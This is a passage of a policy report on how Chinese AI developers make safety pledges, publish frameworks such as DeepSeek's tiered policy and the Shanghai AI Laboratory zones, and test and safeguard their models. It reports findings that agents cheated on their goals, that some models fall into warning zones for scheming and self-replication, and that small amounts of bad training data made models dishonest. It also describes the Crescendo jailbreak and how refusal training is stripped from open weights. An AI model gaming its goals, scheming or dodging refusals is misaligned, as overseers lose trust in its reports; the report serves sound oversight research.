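The Chinese pledge is more detailed on security, with provisions on poisoned data, simulated break-ins and incident response. The Seoul commitments concentrate on preventing outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing unreleased model weights, which the Chinese pledge does not mention by name. Only the Chinese pledge addresses open-source releases. This matters because many Chinese developers publish their weights, although the "appropriate" measures it promises could mean almost anything.

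**Enforcement.** Neither pledge sets a penalty, but CAICT, which belongs to a ministry and coordinates the signatories, follows up on the Chinese one. Singer notes that an AIIA pledge and recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 pledge could become law in a similar way. As of autumn 2026, however, it had not led to any rule on testing for dangerous capabilities, and it contains little that regulators could copy into such a rule.

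### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out their promises, including details of their safety teams and test datasets. It also encouraged them to share methods for evaluating risks. It cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two American safety frameworks built around dangerous capabilities, as examples to follow. The request therefore went further than the pledge, and a company that answered it fully would have published something similar to a safety framework.

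The results appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices covering the six commitments. These included safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. At least four of the 22 signatories therefore disclosed nothing in this round.

Concordia AI, which works closely with Chinese developers and generally welcomes the pledge, called the disclosures "relatively generic". They are brief summaries of common practices, with little detail about individual companies. For example, a reader may learn that companies use red teams, but not whether Tencent's team tested a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or what it found.

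The disclosures also remain unverified. When CAICT presented a new version of the pledge in July 2025, it planned to work with signatories on testing and verification as well as disclosure. Six months later, its research report still described such testing as a future step that could confirm that the companies' disclosures were true and their measures effective.

American companies have had similar problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined an earlier set of pledges and found a structural weakness in how companies account for them. It recommends that companies disclose, unprompted, how they meet each promise, in a form that outsiders can verify. The Chinese disclosures fall short of this standard because CAICT had to request them and outsiders cannot verify them. Still, many voluntary schemes do not collect even this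 much, and the disclosures give CAICT 43 practices that it could test if it goes ahead.

A few examples in CAICT's report indicate which risks the companies had in mind. CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of how a company sets basic limits, mainly on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risk criteria, it cites OpenAI's tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the report is about Chinese industry, CAICT would have had good reason to cite a Chinese signatory's policy on those dangers if one had supplied a policy as detailed as OpenAI's. This suggests that none did, but the evidence is indirect, since CAICT may have chosen OpenAI's policy because it is well known.

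### The disputed second round

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) published the new version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CAICT led the work on the new version.

The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth no longer mentions agents or robots. It now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk situations, but does not specify which fields or situations. A new seventh promise covers both public education about AI and international cooperation, including the exchange of methods for assessing and reducing risks.

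In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) treated the new version as a second round of commitments and wrote that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from it. DeepSeek's absence would be significant if the company had seen a stronger pledge and declined to sign.

A reader commented under the article that it was highly misleading. The reader said that companies had not yet signed the supposed second round because it was only the AIIA's plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises.

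The announcement that Secrss reprinted supports parts of both accounts. It is more than a work plan, because it contains seven complete promises in the same form as the original six. But it presents them as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, none of which was a company when the network was founded, and it lists no company signatories. It also describes plans to put the new version into practice with companies that had signed. DeepSeek's absence from the announcement is therefore poor evidence that it refused anything. DeepSeek had signed the original pledge, and Concordia AI reported new signatories that July but no withdrawals.

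It is less certain whether DeepSeek was among the 18 companies that made disclosures. The commenter says it was, but CAICT's report gives the number of companies without naming them. Even if the commenter is right, the disclosures were so general that taking part is weak evidence about DeepSeek's testing.

### Two readings of the pledge

Singer sees the original pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers are converging. He notes that both made promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, sometimes in identical wording. He also sees a familiar pattern in which China starts a domestic project in its own political language before joining an international one. In 2023, for instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-organised international statement on AI risk.

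Singer wrote in January 2025 that more Chinese companies might join the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days later, which fits his account, but none of the large companies joined, nor did DeepSeek. By October, Singer and his co-authors were reporting that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. He had earlier described a convergence in companies' promises, and had not claimed that their practices were already alike.

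Alex Colville of the China Media Project reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks the state's content standard shows what the signatories mean by *anquan*. He cites sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. Under those questions, promoting human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism. If he is right, a promise to red-team a model could mean testing whether its answers are politically acceptable.

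Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and instead described the government's support for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but added praise for official efforts. These answers show that companies that signed the pledge also apply political controls, even in English, but not how they test their models for cyberattack or biological weapons risks. Colville acknowledges that each company has its own internal safety benchmarks.

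The pledge fits neither reading very well. It is most specific about giving reliable answers in fields such as medicine and finance, and about protecting data and computers. It does not mention socialist values, political content, biological weapons or cyberattacks carried out with AI. Its mention of "uncontrollable elements" comes closest to a catastrophic risk, but this appears in a promise to do research, which does not oblige a company to test its own models for such elements.

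There is better evidence of what CAICT wanted. Its request to signatories used American safety frameworks as models, and at the conference where the new version came out, its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. This supports Singer's view as far as the drafters are concerned. But CAICT also shares the state's interest in content. Its January 2026 report lists the three parts of its safety benchmark as content, data and ethics in one place, and as "bottom lines and red lines", data and ethics in another. The red lines therefore seem to be limits on what a model may say, whereas in a Western safety framework they would usually be limits on dangerous capabilities.

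The two readings therefore disagree less about the facts than about whose intentions matter. CAICT has shown interest in the dangers that the Seoul commitments address, but the companies signed a text that does not oblige them to test for those dangers. Outsiders can hold DeepSeek or Alibaba only to the text those companies signed. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted the 17 companies' commitments along with TC260's governance framework. This shows that the pledge has become part of the international discussion, but it does not make the promises more specific.

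### New pledges in 2026

The Chinese industry pledges that followed in 2026 were about AI agents. The China Internet Association released a pact on protecting personal information when people use agents (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). Baidu was among the companies that signed it in July. The pact addresses a real risk, since an agent that reads someone's messages and makes purchases for them can expose a lot of private information, but this risk is different from those in the Seoul commitments.

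A broader agreement, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, came on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). Its 20 founding organisations, led by CAICT, included Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. Four of the convention's eight measures cover connecting agents, making them compatible, introducing them in industry and widening access to them. The other four cover trust and verification, defences against attack, internal oversight and user protection.

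The measures on defences and oversight could help prevent an agent from acting outside its operator's control. But most of the security language concerns attacks on agents, and no separate measure covers what agents might do to others or testing whether they resist being shut down. TC260's governance framework had described these dangers two months earlier, so the companies' promises were narrower than the government's own account of the risks.

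American companies made a more specific promise on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for his AI company signed an accord at the White House. According to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央广网, they agreed to watch for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent models from breaking into other systems. Each company is to have internal controls, a team responsible for them, an independent outside reviewer and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

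The accord is voluntary, like the Chinese pledges, and sets no penalties, although President Trump called it morally binding. Detailed promises also do not always last. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The accord's outside reviewers could make such a retreat easier to notice if the companies let them publish their findings.

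## Safety frameworks and risk thresholds

As far as the public record shows, DeepSeek is the only one of the nine developers to have published a safety framework with risk thresholds. It published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026, although it had never signed the Seoul commitments. There is no evidence that Zhipu or MiniMax, which did sign, has delivered the framework it promised.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

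Zhipu had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish its safety framework. In July 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had published one and was implementing it. The institute repeated this claim in its November 2025 tracker of the Seoul commitments, but it found no public document from Zhipu when it compared companies' frameworks for the same edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

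The following year, in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu changed its answer to "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and the tracker now lists the framework as unpublished. By 3 June 2026, the cutoff for the index's evidence, the framework was almost 16 months late. Zhipu may have answered incorrectly in 2025, or it may have had another document in mind. Either way, the earlier tracker entry was based on the company's own statement.

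Zhipu may well have an internal risk threshold. In both surveys it reported a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defines as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own framework. Since Zhipu has not published the threshold, outsiders cannot tell which dangers it covers or how close GLM-5.3 came to it.

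Zhipu also said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. In 2025 it said it had not published the plan because its models had not reached that level. In 2026 it said this was because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. Neither reason would justify the missing safety framework, because such a framework has to cover the models Zhipu is building now.

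The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older. Neither was among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR listed in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't assess them. Either company could have published a framework in 2026 without either source recording it.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. In each area, DeepSeek compares its new model with other models and assigns it to one of three tiers:

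- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes a safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight models, but not the best models that people can reach only through an app or API. DeepSeek must analyse how close the risk comes to its "red lines", reduce it, and get approval from a new ethics committee.
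- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best models of any kind. Besides getting the committee's approval, DeepSeek must show that there is a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and keep a written record of this.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

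DeepSeek assesses the publication of weights separately from its own online services. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), it does so because the filters protecting an online service don't come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek's policy therefore requires it to test any model without those filters, in all four risk areas, before publishing the weights. The policy also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, since a model that can deceive people may not tend to.

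The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of the people who approve a release therefore also have a commercial interest in it. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

DeepSeek's policy meets the definition of a safety framework, but the tier it assigns to a model depends on what competitors have released. Suppose the best open-weight model can break into 10 of 20 simulated networks and the best closed model can break into 16. A DeepSeek model that breaks into 12 would be in L2. If another developer then published the weights of a model that breaks into 13, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1 even though its capabilities had not changed.

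This makes some sense because an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But it lets less careful developers raise the level at which DeepSeek's extra precautions begin. According to Epoch AI's October figures, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, and its developer, Zhipu, has no published framework. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 at cyberattacks would be in L1 for that area, so it would need a safety assessment but not the committee's approval. The red lines could provide the fixed limit that the tiers lack, but DeepSeek keeps its record of the safety margin internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the margin was large enough.

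DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European rules in mind. The policy's four risk areas nearly match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code also covers radiological and nuclear risks. The policy's general term for these dangers, "systemic risk", also appears in the EU's AI Act. xAI (2026) cites the code of practice in its framework. As of June 2026, however, DeepSeek had taken no public position on the code.

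刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy is too new to settle this. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, and the assessment came out on 25 November 2026 (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*), about three months after the model became available. The test of the policy will be whether DeepSeek ever delays or withholds weights because of it.

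### The remaining developers

As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no public safety framework from Alibaba. It credits Alibaba with a two-layer approach to safety, in which the Qwen team works on the models and a separate security team adds protection. This description does not specify how much risk Alibaba would accept.

Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent were not on METR's list. The table shows the latest evidence for each company.

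| Company | Promised a framework at Seoul | Published a framework | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes, in summary | December 2026 |
| Zhipu | Yes | No, by its own account | June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes | None found | December 2025 |
| Alibaba | No | None found | June 2026 |
| Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent | No | None found | December 2025 |
| 01.AI (not one of the nine) | Yes | None found | December 2025 |

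### The Shanghai framework

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from outside the companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains the method and applies it to existing models.

The framework divides each danger into three parts. The *deployment environment* is where the model operates and what it can reach. The *threat source* is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself. The *enabling capability* is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. The same capability can carry different risks in different settings. For example, a model that writes working attack code is less dangerous in a sealed laboratory than when it is available to anonymous users with internet access.

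This analysis produces two kinds of threshold. A *red line* marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A *yellow line* is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The two lines create three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is manageable. The developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** The developer must strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model.
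- **Red:** The developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

### From a cyberattack scenario to a zone

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's second report, applies the method to cyberattacks and distinguishes two threat scenarios. In "uplift", a person carries out an attack with the model's help. In "autonomy", the model carries out the whole attack, from exploring the target to achieving the final objective.

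In an autonomy scenario, the environment might be a computer on which the model can run commands and access the internet. The threat source might be a criminal with little technical skill who gives the model a target. The enabling capability would be finding a weakness in the target and turning it into a working attack. Harm can occur in this particular way only if all three are present.

The researchers test uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge isolates a skill that a human attacker might need help with. They test autonomy with PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments in four kinds of scenario. The model must work through several stages of an attack and cope with defences.

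The models quickly solved capture-the-flag challenges of low and medium difficulty. They consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). They usually succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they didn't learn from their errors. A model with these limits can speed up parts of an attack but cannot reliably complete a long one.

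The last step is to compare the results with the two lines. In the 2025 report, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, so all were in the green zone and qualified for routine deployment.

Using test results to assign a model to a risk zone is harder in biology. The laboratory tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures, and whether they had hazardous knowledge and would share it. It could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, but wanted more detailed threat modelling before drawing a firmer conclusion. A high score on such a test does not establish that a model would help someone make a weapon, because they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

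### The results of July 2025 and February 2026

The July 2025 report covered 18 models, including six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The report did not cover any models from the other seven Chinese developers.

The February 2026 report covered 13 models. Eight were Chinese, with two each from Alibaba and ByteDance and one each from MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The other five were Western and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither report covered any models from Baidu or StepFun.

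| Risk area | Zones in July 2025 | New findings in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | Models still failed long, complex tasks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A small share of bad training data could make a model dishonest |
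| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green | Agents cheated on goals and reused unsafe tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New tests of models facing repeated termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No update |

No model crossed a red line in July 2025, but the laboratory noticed that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newer models. It assigned no zone for collusion because that risk depends on how several agents interact as well as on what one model can do.

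The later report's summary describes capabilities and failures but does not place individual models in zones. It says that bad examples making up only 1–5% of the training data were enough to make models dishonest in unrelated subjects. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and might make it dishonest in this way by accident.

Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. Extra training reduced the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36% without weakening their general abilities. Reminders to behave safely were much less effective for agents that change their own memory and tools. These agents kept exploiting flaws in how their success was measured and reusing unsafe tools.

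#### Findings that newer models have overtaken

The reports' main reassurance was the 2025 finding that every tested model was rated green for cyberattacks. That finding no longer holds for the frontier and cannot be applied to models from late 2026. Less than three months after the second report's testing ended, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for less than $50 per run.

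The Chinese results are out of date too. The laboratory tested Zhipu's GLM-4.7, but Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The US government's CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Moonshot has also moved from Kimi K2 to K3.1 Pro. It is therefore unknown whether the newer models are in the yellow or red zone.

The biological results are older still, because the second report did not update them, and they cover only models available before 10 July 2025. Liu and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly fivefold between July 2025 and December 2026. Task length measures agents' general abilities, not biological knowledge, but this growth is a good reason to repeat the tests.

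### Comparison with Meta's thresholds

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version of 7 April 2026) also uses three levels, which the Future of Life Institute describes in its index. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not contribute substantially to a scenario that leads to catastrophe, and "high" if deploying it could. It is "critical" if even continuing to develop it could contribute substantially, or if deploying it could uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

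Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models for cyberattack risks in similar ways. Meta starts with simple challenges, treats models that score below a set level as "moderate or lower", and gives the rest more complex challenges. Shanghai AI Laboratory combines isolated tasks with longer attacks. In biology and chemistry, Meta discloses no performance threshold, and the laboratory could not firmly place most models on either side of its yellow line. Both have therefore made more progress on measuring cyber risks than biological ones.

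The frameworks differ more in which risks they cover. Meta sets thresholds for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. The Shanghai reports also cover persuasion, and most models were already in the yellow zone for it in 2025. The Shanghai framework would require stronger safeguards for such a model, whereas a developer following Meta's framework could release it without applying any persuasion threshold.

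The most important difference is that Meta wrote its thresholds for its own releases. California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this as part of a wider trend of legislators using company frameworks to hold developers to account. But Meta can still rewrite its policy, and the Future of Life Institute lists the company among the developers that have weakened or dropped promises to pause near a red line.

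### A framework that binds no developer

Shanghai AI Laboratory can put a model in the red zone, but it cannot make Alibaba or Moonshot suspend anything, because neither company agreed to the framework. The result is therefore a research finding, though staying below the red line would be a condition for release if the line were in a company's own policy.

Another problem is that both reports tested models that were already available, and seven of the 13 models in the second report had open weights. If one of those seven had crossed a red line, its developer could have stopped offering the model but could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded. To prevent that, the laboratory would need access to models before release, and developers would have to agree to wait for the results.

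The laboratory's independence has advantages, though. It applied the same tests to Chinese and American models, and it had no product launch at stake when it reported that models from both countries were persuasive enough to cause concern. Its reports also include dangerous-capability test results for models from developers that have published no safety framework, including Moonshot and MiniMax.

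A developer could combine the two approaches by adopting the laboratory's thresholds in its own policy and letting outsiders test each model before release. DeepSeek has done part of this by publishing tiers and commissioning an assessment from Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework. But DeepSeek measures its tiers against other companies' models, and its own committee decides whether to publish the weights.

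## What each developer publishes about testing its models

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for their models. In *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (October 2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found a published result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. China Economic Review notes that only nine of the models had one by the day of launch.

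The developers that published test results in their 2024 and 2025 technical reports mostly tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests, and rarely tested how much it could help an attacker. Tencent went further in November 2026, when it published a system card for its flagship model Hy4.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis counted a safety result only if it could match the result to a specific model, so a company's general statement that it red-teams its models would not count.

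| What the company made public | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim about safety testing, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention to the press or investors only | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

Developers published 22 of the 31 test results after releasing the model. Results published after release are more useful for closed models than for open-weight ones, because the developer can still add a filter or withdraw access.

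The count also includes every kind of safety result, whether the model was scored on questions about discrimination or on simulated cyberattacks. The share of releases with a published dangerous-capability result is therefore at most 3.6%, and probably lower.

CAICT tested 15 models in 2025, but ChinAI notes that most of the results are anonymous, so outsiders cannot use them. If CAICT had named every model, up to 15 more models would have had a public result, almost half as many as SemiAnalysis found in total.

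#### Model sizes, flagships and old releases

The 3.6% may be misleading because SemiAnalysis counted every size of Alibaba's Qwen models as a separate release. A developer may test the largest model in a family carefully and see no reason to publish a separate result for a version small enough to run on a phone.

Alibaba accounts for 238 of the 857 releases and 7 of the 31 results. Without it, 24 of 619 releases have a result, or 3.9%, so the many Qwen sizes do not explain why the share is so low. But other companies also publish several versions of a model, so counting each version separately may still lower the share. Tencent, for example, released Hy4 Preview in August 2026 in a standard version and a compressed one. Users could learn a good deal about the compressed version from a safety test of the standard one.

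Counting only flagship models could give a quite different share. If each of the nine companies had released ten flagships since 2021, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different flagship, 34% of the 90 flagships would have a result and 10% would have had one by launch. Those are the highest shares possible with 90 flagships. The true share could therefore be many times 3.6% while most flagships still had no published safety result.

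A single percentage for almost six years can't show whether companies have recently begun to publish more. It also combines old models with recent ones. A missing cyber evaluation from 2021 is much less worrying than one from 2026, because a language model from 2021 could do little for an attacker.

SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure does not establish how far they trail Western ones. It would be unfair to compare that share of all Chinese releases with the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic issue for their leading models. A fair comparison would either include the many small models that Google, Meta and Microsoft have released or leave out small models on both sides.

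### What the technical reports of 2024 and 2025 tested

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives only one safety result, which measures how well V3 judges other models' answers. V3 scored 87.0% on the safety questions in RewardBench, a test in which a model must pick the better of two answers. This score doesn't show whether V3 itself refuses harmful requests, because a model can recognise that a refusal is the better answer and still comply when someone asks it for help.

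DeepSeek's first paper on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, contained no safety test results. The paper did say that R1 did worse than V3 on a set of factual questions in Chinese because it refused to answer some of them after safety training.

In September 2025, after peer review, *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 paper that added a long safety evaluation. DeepSeek tested R1 on six public sets of questions and on its own set, which covered 28 kinds of harm. It also tested R1 in 50 languages and tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

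DeepSeek judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, roughly level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Safety improved when DeepSeek added the filter it uses in its online service. DeepSeek acknowledged that open models, which people can run without the filter, are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. It also warned that further training could weaken R1's built-in protection.

DeepSeek published its safety test results for R1 eight months after releasing the model's weights. HarmBench, one of the public question sets it used, includes requests for help with cybercrime and with chemical and biological weapons, so the tests covered some severe dangers. However, they measured only whether R1 would answer such requests, not how useful the answers would be. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 also came out after that model's weights were released.

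**Zhipu.** Zhipu's August 2025 report on GLM-4.5 includes results from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about ethics, illegal activities, mental and physical health, offensiveness, privacy, and bias. GLM-4.5 chose the right answer about 90% of the time and did worst on bias. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it has the same weakness as V3's score, because choosing the safe option from a list is easier than refusing a persistent user. Zhipu later published a separate capability evaluation note for GLM-5.3.

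**Moonshot.** The July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a more demanding test. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming tool, to generate harmful requests in categories including crime, privacy and security. It then disguised the requests or put pressure on the model. Encoding a request as a string of letters and digits made little difference. Crescendo, a technique that starts with harmless questions and works towards the harmful one, was more effective against the models Moonshot tested.

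That finding is useful to anyone building a filter, because a filter that reads each message separately may miss a request spread over ten messages. The criminal requests also covered cybercrime and weapons. As with R1, however, Moonshot measured refusals.

**Alibaba** published safety figures for Qwen2 in 2024. Its staff used prompts likely to jailbreak a model, in several languages, about illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy. The largest Qwen2 model gave harmful answers to about 23% of the prompts on pornography, close to GPT-4's rate, but to very few of the others. The report on Qwen3, in May 2025, included no comparable safety test, although Qwen3 was the more capable model. The closest test checked whether the model noticed false premises in questions.

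MiniMax's report on M1 (June 2025) and ByteDance's report on Seed1.5-Thinking (April 2025) included scores for mathematics, coding and factual accuracy, but no safety results.

These reports are from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may now publish different information with each model. The reports still show that a published safety result may be weak evidence about severe risks. Heron's staff gave a model a network to attack, but none of the tests described above did.

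### Tencent's documents on Hy4

The model card Tencent published with the weights of Hy4 Preview in August 2026 contains no safety results. It lists known limitations, such as the model spending too long on complex tasks and checking its own work too often. Tencent added that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks", and credited user reports with much of the improvement in the previous model, Hy3.

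Although this is a sensible way to find bugs in office software, it is a poor way to find dangerous capabilities in an open-weight model, because a criminal who discovers one has no reason to report it. According to the model card, Tencent's security experts helped build the training data. That would have been a good reason to publish a cyber evaluation, even if their work was purely defensive.

Tencent changed its approach for the finished model, Hy4. At the launch on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights within days, along with system cards focused on cybersecurity and biological safety (Tencent, 2026). It released the weights on 20 November with what TechNode calls a safety evaluation card (*Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). The system card is 81 pages long and includes third-party evaluations of frontier risks.

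The results came out at the same time as Hy4's weights, but 16 days after Tencent launched the model. The release of the weights is the more important date for irreversible risks. However, people had been able to download Hy4 Preview, a model of the same size, since August, so an attacker could already have had a closely related model for almost three months. Tencent says that Hy4 is better at long tasks and research, so tests of Hy4 don't directly measure what the preview can do.

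Hy4 came out too late to be included in SemiAnalysis's count. Adding it would raise the share of releases with a published result only from 3.6% to 3.7%. However, one detailed system card for a flagship model may be more useful to outsiders than brief results for a dozen small models.

#### Accuracy, cyberattacks and self-improvement

In its launch announcement for Hy4, Tencent reported a hallucination rate of 7.2%, down from 12.95% for the preview, and said errors from unsupported assumptions had fallen from 23.1% to 5.6%. These figures come from internal evaluations, so outsiders would need the test questions to check them.

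China's national standard counts inaccurate content as a safety risk, but these figures don't measure the risk of cyberattacks. If anything, a model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to attackers as well as to legitimate users.

Cybersecurity also needed its own test because leaving data out of training does not guarantee that a model lacks a skill. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make misuse harder, but a model may acquire much of the same skill from ordinary programming. Hy4 can also operate a computer through both typed commands and the screen, which the announcement presents as new. A test made up only of questions would not measure what Hy4 can do with those tools.

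In the same announcement, Tencent says Hy4 is entering the next stage of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to develop better AI. This capability matters for loss of control. Working through a Tencent system called Hyra 2.0, Hy4 improved the infrastructure for training smaller models with the same architecture. This is far from a model redesigning itself without human control, but TC260 had urged vigilance about self-improvement two months earlier. Tencent presented the work as an achievement and named only cybersecurity and biological safety as the focus of its safety efforts.

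Tencent has also shown that it can organise large evaluations with outsiders. To compare Hy4 with other models on financial work, it recruited 213 professionals, 153 of them from other institutions, who judged the answers to 579 tasks without knowing which model had written them. Hy4 scored 3.04, ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 at 2.97 and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 at 2.68 each. A study of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack would be harder, since both the tasks and the answers could be dangerous, but Tencent has already managed to find enough outside experts and design a blind comparison for finance.

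METR's December 2025 list of safety frameworks included none from Tencent. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how bad Hy4's results would have had to be for Tencent to withhold the weights.

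## Safeguards and decisions about release

Withholding the weights is a developer's last chance to keep a model from people who would misuse it. Before that, the developer can choose what the model learns, train it to refuse harmful requests and put filters on its own service. Tencent, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba took steps of this kind between August and November 2026. Only some of these steps still work once someone has downloaded the model.

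### What survives a download

If a developer leaves material on writing attack code out of the training data, the model may never learn to write such code. Every copy of the weights then lacks the skill, and anyone who wants to add it needs suitable data, computing power and expertise to train the model further.

Refusal training is easier to undo. It teaches the model to turn down certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with examples of compliant answers. CAISI warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well the safeguards resist clever prompts.

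A developer can apply its filters, log usage and close customers' accounts only when the model runs on its own servers. Another company that hosts the model can add its own filters, but nothing technical forces it to.

Heron 3, the invented model, broke into 8 of 20 simulated networks before Heron added refusal training and a filter, and into 2 afterwards. The lower figure applies only to Heron's own service. If Heron published the weights, an attacker who removed the refusals would have a model that could again break into 8 networks, and might raise that to 10 by training it on attack code. If Heron had left such code out of Heron 3's training data, the attacker might have started with a model that could break into only 5.

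| Measure | After download | How someone can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out of training | Still works | Train the model on the missing material |
| Refusal training | Works until someone removes it | Train the model to comply |
| Filters, logs and account bans | Absent | Run the model without them |
| Licence conditions | Apply in law only | Ignore them |
| Keeping the weights closed | Nothing to download | Steal the weights |

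### Tencent and Moonshot limit hacking skills

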